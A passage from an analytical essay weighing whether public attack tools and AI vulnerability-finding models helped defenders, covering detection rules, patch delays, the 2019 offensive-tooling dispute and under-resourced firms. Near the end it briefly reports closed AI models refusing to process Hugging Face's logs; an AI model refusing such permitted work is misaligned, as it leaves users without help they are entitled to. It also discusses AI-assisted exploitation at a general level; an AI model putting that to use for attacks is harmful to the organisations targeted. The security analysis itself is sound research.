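| Mimikatz | Anyone | Changes to Windows | Over two years for the first, about 11 for the strongest default | Yes, for the secrets they cover | None |
| Cobalt Strike | Vetted buyers, and criminals with cracked copies | Signatures and server takedowns | About ten years to Google's signatures | Often not | Beacon fell from 28% to 2% of Mandiant's cases, for several reasons |
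| Atomic Red Team and ATT&CK Evaluations | Anyone; the evaluations only cover vendors that join | Rehearsed attacks | Minutes for one test | Depends on the rule being tested | Product scores |
| CTF puzzles | Anyone who enters | Training | No figure | Skills can carry over to new tools | Higher contest ranks in one group |
| ARTEX | Anyone | Official alerts and advice | About four months to the FBI's alert | Rules for older techniques still match, for now | None |
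| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Fixes for flaws the model found | Disclosures rose within months | Yes, once users install the fix | Disclosures up about 120%, with no clear fall in the number of flaws exploited |

Only the rows for Cobalt Strike and Mythos Preview include before-and-after figures on real attacks, and both products were restricted. Nobody has made such a comparison for tools that anyone could download. The claim that openness helped is therefore based on practitioners' judgement, and the four conditions can only show whether defensive reuse is a plausible reason why openness helped.

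### What defenders learned from published code

Published exploits gave rule writers details that were hard to find elsewhere, as the CitectSCADA case and the tests by Shoaib and colleagues showed.

Published code also helps defenders find malware that borrows from it. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer compared 80 public attack projects with a large collection of malware, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). Intezer searched for programs containing MemoryModule, a public library for loading code directly into memory, and found many tools of the North Korean group Lazarus that almost no product had detected. Program code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program, so a signature for a borrowed library can catch malware that no defender has seen before.

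Publication added much less in other cases. SATAN looked for weaknesses that were already public, ATT&CK was based on real intrusions, and defenders learned to recognise Cobalt Strike without an open release, although they did so late.

So defenders learned most from publication when they needed the exact details of one exploit, and even that advantage may be shrinking. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only an older AI model, the official descriptions and the public history of changes to the code. A rule writer could do the same in private instead of waiting for somebody to publish an exploit.

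### Who did the work

The best reason to expect reuse to work on a large scale is that a few specialists can do the work for everybody else. Once Splunk or Emerging Threats has written a rule, any number of networks can install it without their owners having to read an exploit.

Even so, eight of the 45 flaws that Shoaib and colleagues studied never received a rule. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes rule writing as a persistent bottleneck. Earlier language-model systems only partly removed it, because a person still had to work out from the raw evidence what the attack did.

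People who publish attack tools often justify it as a help to defenders but leave the defensive work to others. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 prototypes that use language models for hacking. The most common justification for publishing them, given in 60% of the publications, was that they would help defenders prepare. Only three publications gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or had the prototype suggest repairs.

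Specialists have fairly reliably adapted the best-known exploits and attack tools for defense. Ordinary system owners have been worse at acting on the results, as shown by the penetration test findings they have left unfixed.

### An exploit on day 0 and a rule on day 22

Suppose a researcher publishes an exploit on day 0. Attacks start on day 5, and a detection rule comes out on day 22. Half of all organisations install the rule by day 40, and the other half still haven't by day 90. An organisation counts as exposed while attackers are using the exploit and it has neither the rule nor a fix.

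If the quick half all install the rule on day 40, they are exposed for 35 days. By day 90, the slow half have been exposed for 85 days and remain exposed. The table shows the effect of changing one thing.

| Change | Quick half, days exposed | Slow half, days exposed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 85 | 60 |
| The rule is ready on day 0, with the same 18 days to install it | 13 | 85 | 49 |
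| The quick half install the rule on the day it appears | 17 | 85 | 51 |
| The slow half also install the rule on day 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| An automatic update fixes the flaw for everyone on day 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Writing the rule sooner helps the quick organisations most, and a program like Encore could remove the delay in writing it. Across all organisations, persuading the slow half to install the rule saves more than twice as much as writing it sooner. Over the first 62 days, however, the two changes would save the same amount. The automatic update does best, and unlike a rule it also removes the flaw.

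Some real cases move at about this speed. *RuleAutoPilot* mentions a flaw with no reported attacks when it was disclosed, but intruders were active on vulnerable machines within five days. By then, defenders were already sharing a recording of the attack and rules made from it, so a three-week delay isn't inevitable. But *Security* (2018), a study of Snort signatures released between 2007 and 2016, found that a significant share came out two weeks or more after the flaw was publicly recorded.

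Many attacks start much later. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) puts the median time from disclosure to the first dated evidence of exploitation at 298 days, excluding entries that catalogues added in batches. If most attacks came that late, a rule on day 22 would usually precede them. But the first dated evidence may appear long after the first attack, and the results depend heavily on what counts as evidence. An earlier version of the data recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

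Rules have therefore often come too late to stop the fastest attackers, but early enough to help organisations that install them against the many who follow.

### What attackers could not edit away

The defences that were quickest to produce have mostly been the weakest. An attacker can evade a signature about as fast as an analyst can write it. Microsoft's changes to Windows took longer, but they also work against a rewritten Mimikatz.

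Patches are durable and arrive fairly quickly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* found that when the first evidence of a patch came after disclosure, the median delay was 13 days. So in many cases a patch probably exists before the first detection rule, and the rule mainly protects people who have not installed the patch.

Encore's rules come closest to being both quick and hard to evade. They caught most altered attacks, and they also detected attacks on nine of the ten test flaws disclosed after March 2024, when Shoaib and colleagues stopped changing Encore's map of library calls. However, nobody has tested the rules against an attacker who had studied them.

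### The 2019 dispute over offensive security tools

In 2019 security professionals argued, mostly on Twitter, about whether researchers should keep releasing attack tools to everyone. Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security company FireEye, set off much of the argument. In *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, Miessler quotes him as accepting that such tools serve security, but saying that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it".

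In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argued that publishing attack tools worked against defenders, who had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive. Penetration testers and researchers were now covering development costs that intruders used to bear themselves, while defenders paid to respond to the attacks. He also argued that publication passed methods from a few advanced groups to every criminal.

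Bejtlich's other complaint was that a tool anyone can download gives little clue to who used it. Litvak found an example in Turla, a group linked to Russia, which had been using Metasploit to start its intrusions. If an attempt failed, it left defenders with traces of a generic tool.

Opponents replied that capable attackers would manage without public tools. Amit Serper, a security researcher, wrote that if advanced groups could not use PowerShell Empire, they would create something unknown. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a direct reply to Thompson, added that attackers who use unmodified public tools are much more likely to get caught. It cited Cobalt Strike as proof that criminals also get restricted tools. It also said that Delpy released Mimikatz as open source only after spies had stolen it at a conference in Russia. If that is right, publication gave defenders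 code that at least one attacker already had.

Others worried more about who would lose access. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019) outlines arguments from several positions. One is that people without money or connections learn the trade from shared code. Another is that if the law exempted professionals, tools would leak from them to criminals, and the ban would restrict only defenders.

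*Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post defending Thompson, said the best objection was that attackers would build their own tools. It answered that criminals also have limited resources, so a gang that spends three months writing a framework has three months less for breaking into networks. The post also doubted that even a quarter of organisations could respond quickly to new tools and signatures, and proposed a survey to find out.

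Both sides were partly right, because they were often talking about different attackers. Litvak found public code in malware from groups at every level of skill. The least skilled copied it with little understanding and often forgot to remove telltale text. They could hardly have written the code themselves, so publication helped them a great deal, but it also made them easier to catch. State groups could have paid for their own tools, so publication mainly saved them money and helped hide their identity.

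Litvak told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on the benefits. He had particular doubts about command-and-control frameworks and remote access tools, because they give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in.

Miessler leaned towards publishing more tools, provided that defenders could learn from them, but many organisations may be unable to do so. A tweet that Miessler reproduces cites a 2018 Gartner study of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no security staff.

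### Organisations that gain little from other people's work

Murphy and Stone call organisations like these "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. The British government found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

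Equifax, a US credit-reporting agency, had far more resources than most of these firms and still failed in the same way. In March 2017 the makers of Struts, free software for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax started patching at once and finished within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax didn't notice for two and a half months. The attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans.

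A scan with a public exploit might have found the forgotten application, but only if someone had run it against the right machine. Years earlier, auditors had told Equifax to make an accurate inventory of its systems and to automate patching, and the company had done neither in time.

Trailing-edge firms benefit most when a supplier does everything for them. If a browser maker uses an attack tool to find a flaw in its browser and sends out an automatic update, even a company without security staff is protected. The company doesn't get this help with software it wrote itself or with products whose makers have gone out of business.

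Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge firms escaped serious attacks largely because too few skilled attackers were available to bother with them. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more on security only after serious damage, when trained staff may be hard to hire. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is consistent with this forecast, but nobody has shown that trailing-edge firms suffered most of the increase.

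### Other reasons openness might have helped

If defensive reuse was the main reason openness helped, protection should have improved after defenders got a tool, and mostly for people who used the tool or installed what others had made from it. We would expect different patterns if the main reason was something else.

Openness may have helped because publicity forces vendors to fix their products. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hacking as evidence against companies' claims that their products are secure. If publicity explains the benefit, a convincing demonstration or a threat to publish should lead to fixes even when no outsider reuses the code.

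Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, relies on the threat of publication. According to Happe and Cito, it gives vendors 90 days to release a fix, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Murphy and Stone cite Google's figure that vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws before the deadline, counting extensions. Those fixes came before publication, so outsiders had nothing to reuse. There is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, but in the early 2000s, before such deadlines were common, vendors often delayed disclosure or threatened to sue the researchers.

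If automatic updates explain why people were safer, those facing the same public exploit should fare differently depending on how fixes reach them. Heartbleed is close to a natural experiment. Owners of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, while owners of firewalls and industrial controllers that contained the same faulty code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to release a fix. Some never got one because the manufacturer had gone out of business. All of these owners faced the same public exploit, so its publication cannot explain why some were safe so much sooner.

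The EternalBlue exploit, which hackers leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), also shows the importance of updates. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* counts the leak as a success for openness because it led to fixes. But by Murphy and Stone's account, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch about a month before a working exploit was public. Patched computers were immune, but a month after the exploit became public, the WannaCry worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of others, causing more than $4 billion in losses.

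Software may also have become safer because engineers learned to design it better. If so, a system's protection should depend mainly on how new it is, and attacks without a public tool should have become harder too. Credential Guard partly fits this explanation, since Microsoft built it on a general method of isolation. A good test would compare how soon Microsoft removed Windows weaknesses that had a famous public tool with how soon it removed similar ones that did not. If there was no difference, publication probably mattered little.

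The last explanation is that attackers would have had the tools anyway, so publication did defenders almost no harm. If so, restricting a tool should make little difference to attacks. The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike support this explanation, as does the spike of activity in the honeypot study one day before a Metasploit release. Litvak's results count against it, because attackers would have little reason to copy so much public code if their own were equally good. Bejtlich points out that when an advanced group uses a public tool, nobody can be sure whether the group ever had a private one.

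Automatic updates and pressure on vendors are the best-supported explanations, and they probably account for more of the lasting protection than reuse does. They overlap somewhat with reuse. Mimikatz gave Microsoft a working attack to test its changes against and also made the problem hard to deny. But where no vendor would or could fix the product, reuse mostly gave defenders better alerts.

### When publishing knowledge favours defence

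Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to judge a publication. They ask what attackers and defenders could have learned without it, and how well each side can use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread.

Publishing software flaws often helps defenders by this standard, because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaws themselves and vendors can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper on how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

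The older attack tools differ in the same way. An administrator could fix most of the weaknesses SATAN reported by changing a setting, and many Metasploit exploits target flaws that already have patches. Mimikatz is closer to the master keys, because Microsoft had to redesign part of Windows to counter it. Cobalt Strike's Beacon needs no particular flaw once it is running, so defenders had nothing to patch and could only detect it or take its servers offline. This agrees with Litvak's doubts about command-and-control frameworks. A single judgement on whether open attack tools helped defenders hides these differences.

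A publication most helps attackers who can use it but couldn't produce it themselves. Suppose that of 100 criminal groups, ten can write a certain exploit, 50 can only run a published one and 40 can do neither. Publishing the exploit adds 50 attackers. Now suppose somebody releases a capable AI model, and with its help 60 groups can write the exploit, 35 can only run a published one and five can do neither. Publishing the exploit now adds only 35 attackers, but releasing the model has enabled 50 more groups to write it, and probably many other exploits.

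Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common defence of publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Litchfield argues that criminals would have the tools even if no researcher published anything, and that argument passes this test.

In 2020 the two researchers thought that publishing AI research would help defenders less than publishing software flaws does, because AI can imitate people and society has no easy fix for that. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and people cannot simply stop trusting familiar voices.

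Detection has limits too. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that articles that had passed Grover's detector were harder to recognise afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Luo's adaptive malware got past a behavioural detector after a few rounds.

An AI model that attacks software is closer to the older tools in one respect, because vendors can patch the flaws it finds. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, up from an average of about 21 a month in 2025, according to Happe and colleagues. One Firefox version included 271 fixes that came from using Mythos Preview.

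But patching one flaw doesn't fix the others a model can find, and someone has to check every report. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices, stopped paying for reports in early 2026 after AI-generated nonsense overwhelmed them and the share of useful reports fell from about 15% to 5%. Reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend several hours a day on good ones. Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, partly because defenders are already overloaded, although the agents may eventually bring penetration tests to organisations that cannot afford them now.

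How much open weights help a defender also depends on what it already has. Microsoft and Apple had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so weaker open models add little for them. Hugging Face gained much more from GLM-5.2 because the closed models had refused to process its logs, and it had the staff and machines to run a replacement. Most trailing-edge firms have neither the staff nor the machines, so they will benefit mainly when a supplier uses such a model to find a flaw and sends them the repaired product.
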